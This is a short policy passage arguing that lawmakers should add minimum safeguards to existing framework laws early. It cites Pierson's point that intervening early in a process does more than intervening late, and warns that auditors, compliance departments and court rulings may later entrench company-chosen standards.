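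Lawmakers could add minimum safeguards to the existing framework laws, and Pierson's account suggests they should do it early. He notes that the same push is more likely to change the outcome early in a process than late. Few companies have frameworks now, and they still rewrite them often. In ten years there may be auditors, compliance departments and court rulings that all rely on companies choosing their own standards, and many people would then have a reason to keep it that way.
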